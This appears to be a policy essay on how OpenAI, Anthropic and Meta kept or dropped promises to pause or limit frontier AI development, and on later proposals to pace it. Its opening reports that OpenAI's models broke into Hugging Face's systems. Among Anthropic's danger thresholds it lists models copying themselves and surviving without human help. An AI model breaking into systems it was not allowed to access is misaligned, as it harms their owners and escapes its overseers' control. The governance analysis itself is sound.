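*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its forthcoming model, Astra, also appeared to be near the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Charter was not the reason for the slowdown. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

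The framework commits OpenAI to stopping further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI was supposed to add the necessary safeguards before any model reached that level, but it had not updated the document since April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had to improvise the safeguards for Astra.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking this framework, but the promise to stop development at the Critical level appears only in the older, voluntary one. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own published rules gives them a reason to publish weaker rules, unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

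### How Anthropic tied training to safeguards

Anthropic made the most detailed promise on pace. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023 and dealt with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by a model. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against theft by criminals and terrorists. Before Anthropic deployed it, experts had to try to get dangerous help from the model and fail.

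Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still be below the danger level.

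If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume training if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise, it had to finish the safeguards first. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

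In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic ruled out the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab later used for their open-weight models. It would not count other companies' models as part of the existing risk when measuring the danger of its own, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". The policy would also have made it very hard to publish the weights of a level 3 model, because the expert tests had to cover anything users could do with the weights, including fine-tuning. Anthropic noted that such a model might never pass.

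Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic broadened the exception in its 2024 second version so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. For more than a year before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the promise had therefore depended on what rivals did.

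### What Anthropic dropped and kept

The policy did change how Anthropic worked. In May 2025, the company turned on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. These protections include software that blocks questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, but his explanation is plausible. Blocking dangerous answers reliably took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public deadline gave them a reason to do it.

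Anthropic had been loosening the details of its commitments for some time. In 2024, it changed the interval between its regular tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also removed the fixed sixfold margin because nobody could measure it confidently. In May 2025, the month it activated level 3, it excluded technically sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security had to stop.

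The rewrite of February 2026 went much further.

| | Earlier versions | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a stronger model | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | No excuse in 2023; possible grounds for lowering safeguards from 2024 | Main reason for not promising to act alone |
| Protection against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons | Required before release of a level 3 model | Maintain or improve existing protection |
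| Security against theft by governments | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

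The policy therefore does not commit Anthropic to a delay when several companies are close together and one is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would still have to explain its decision in a risk report. If the explanation relied heavily on the danger from other companies' models, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would have to approve it.

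The company has since made smaller revisions. In April, it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Being free to pause isn't much of a commitment, but the trust's power over reviews might be a useful check.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to its tests, which had not produced the clear warnings it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models come out before such trials end. Another reason was that American politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable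 to achieve the strictest security, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that when crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it come under pressure. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready in time without either pausing, possibly for years, or adopting security so strict that it would slow the company just as much.

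So Anthropic gave up the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. Karnofsky sees the change as correcting a design flaw, and the promise did put pressure on assessors. But any promise that costs money creates the same pressure, including the two conditional delays in the new policy. Independent assessors would reduce it, but the February version required outside review only for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic had cut important information from the public report.

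Ambiguous tests don't fully explain the change either. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in 2025 but turned on the level 3 protections anyway, because it couldn't show that the risk was low. It could have applied that rule to later levels too. The difference was that the level 3 protections were manageable, whereas the next ones might have meant stopping for years.

### Meta's case for openness and its retreat

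Meta's best-known position was its support for releasing models openly. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that closed models wouldn't be out of reach of hostile governments, which could steal the weights. He also said companies could adapt an open model to their own needs without depending on one supplier.

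Zuckerberg openly explained how releasing models served Meta's interests. The company didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. It also didn't earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away wouldn't hurt its revenue. These business reasons made the policy believable, but they also meant that Meta's openness depended on its business plans. Zuckerberg had already said in an interview that April that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible.

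Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) turned that reservation into rules covering cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed, Meta would rate it "High" and not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a scenario, Meta would rate it "Critical" and stop development, so the framework limited pace as well as release. However, Meta rated its own models, and deciding whether help is "significant" takes a good deal of judgement.

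In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to run, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors. Meta had announced a very large Llama 4 model that spring but had not released it.

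In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to publish later versions.

Meta had not promised to publish every model, and its framework forbade some releases but didn't require any, so keeping a model closed broke no explicit commitment. A company can cite safety for keeping a model closed even when its stronger motive is to stop rivals from copying it, and Zuckerberg had mentioned both reasons. People who had built products on Llama expecting the next version to be free had the most cause to complain.

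### Who could have held the companies to their word

All three companies made their promises before they knew what they would have to give up to keep them. When OpenAI offered to step aside in 2018, it had little to lose, because it had no ChatGPT and AGI seemed far away. Meta published weights while it was trying to catch up with companies that sold closed models. Anthropic made its promise to pause when its models were, in its own words, essentially chat interfaces.

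Hardly anyone outside the three companies was in a position to object when the promises became harder to keep. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company published the new version. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares. OpenAI is a partial exception because of its agreements with the attorneys general, and it is the only one of the three whose old promise is still formally in place. That may be a coincidence, but it is harder for a company to remove a promise written into an agreement with a state.

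Staff and the public can embarrass a company that breaks its word, and Karnofsky says the policies relied more on this than on rigid commitments. Embarrassment works better when a promise is easy to understand and check, such as "We will pause", because journalists can easily report that the company broke it. It is much harder to embarrass a company over whether the argument in a risk report is strong enough.

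### Whether a promise should depend on rivals

In its defence, Anthropic makes the familiar argument that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and think it better for the company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it won't honour. The old version would also have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk its models added.

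Critics reply that a promise matters only when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. If a company may drop its promise whenever a rival behaves badly, the promise stops applying when it is most needed. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep going without breaking their word.

Conditional promises can work if both sides agree on a trigger and trust someone to check whether it has been met. Countries make arms-control agreements on this basis. Anthropic's new policy sets conditions but leaves Anthropic to judge whether they hold, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

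Another question is whether Anthropic misled people into thinking its policy was binding. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

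The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had always thought the policy empty, though another participant asked where he had said so beforehand. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before Anthropic rewrote the policy, predicted that the company wouldn't pause to wait for good enough safeguards.

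A pause can also work as a signal. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky thinks it more likely that people would have accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm, because the evidence of danger was still unclear. OpenAI's slowdown in August is limited evidence of how far a pause sets a company back. The company stopped some training, restarted its largest run within weeks and still had one of the leading models that autumn. But a pause of a few weeks after a public accident is little guide to the effects of one that lasts a year.

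### The turn to collective limits

If no company can realistically slow down alone, the obvious answer is a rule for all of them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Karnofsky's earlier collaborators had already supported voluntary policies but warned that these were no substitute for regulation. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

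In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. He asked for an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors can break that law by agreeing to limit what they produce. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman supported the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Altman then said that OpenAI would start without waiting for an exemption or a new law. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), the company now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the shift would have a downside but thought it worthwhile.

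Anthropic's 2023 policy set conditions for training and required tests during it, so it doesn't fit Altman's description of earlier frameworks as focused mainly on releasing finished models. Companies had already promised limits on training and found them hard to keep. Writing a safety case before a training run is useful, but OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

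A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between half and three-quarters of a four-month lead if work stopped completely, but work would continue because engineers could keep using older models. How much of the lead was lost would depend on how much faster the new model made their research, and the wait would matter most when the speed-up was large. That makes it better targeted than a fixed-length pause for everyone.

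### Critics of the companies and of their plan

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. They do have that interest, since a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for compliance far more easily than a new competitor can, but a self-interested proposal can still be good. The charge also leaves a company like Anthropic few options, because it may fall behind if it slows down alone, and people accuse it of trying to control the market if it asks for rules that apply to everyone. It would be better to judge the accusation by who had to comply, who chose the evaluators and whether the rules also slowed the largest companies.

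Others thought the companies had lost the right to lead the effort. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The employees who signed the July letter had instead pressed for limits while keeping their jobs. Resignations can draw public attention and make it harder for a company to recruit, but they also remove some of the people most likely to notice a broken promise, a serious loss when nobody outside the company can check.

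On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic didn't deserve its reputation for caution, but they can't all have wanted AI to develop at the same pace.

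### Which proposals would cover open-weight developers

Bengio's appeal and the November statement put pressure on particular companies but would not set rules for open-weight developers. OpenAI's safety cases would cover an open-weight model only if OpenAI trained it and expected a large gain in capability.

Amodei's plan is aimed at leading developers, so it could cover an American company that trained a frontier model and published the weights. It would have little influence over Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, and it would leave out most volunteer and academic projects, whose models are far behind the frontier. The July letter asked for an international effort, which could in principle reach Chinese developers, but the letter called for tools to make pacing possible and didn't set limits itself.

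The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's 2026 policy would restrict open weights the most. Once a model could help people with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would need to show that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights made a catastrophe significantly more likely. A developer that publishes the weights can hardly show this, because anyone can download them. The recommendations would therefore effectively ban publishing such models, though Anthropic has no power to impose a ban.

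For an open model, the 60-to-90-day wait would slow development only if the rule also delayed publication of the weights. A company with a closed model can keep its own engineers from using it to build the next one. If the company published the weights on the first day, every other laboratory could start using the model at once while the company's engineers waited.
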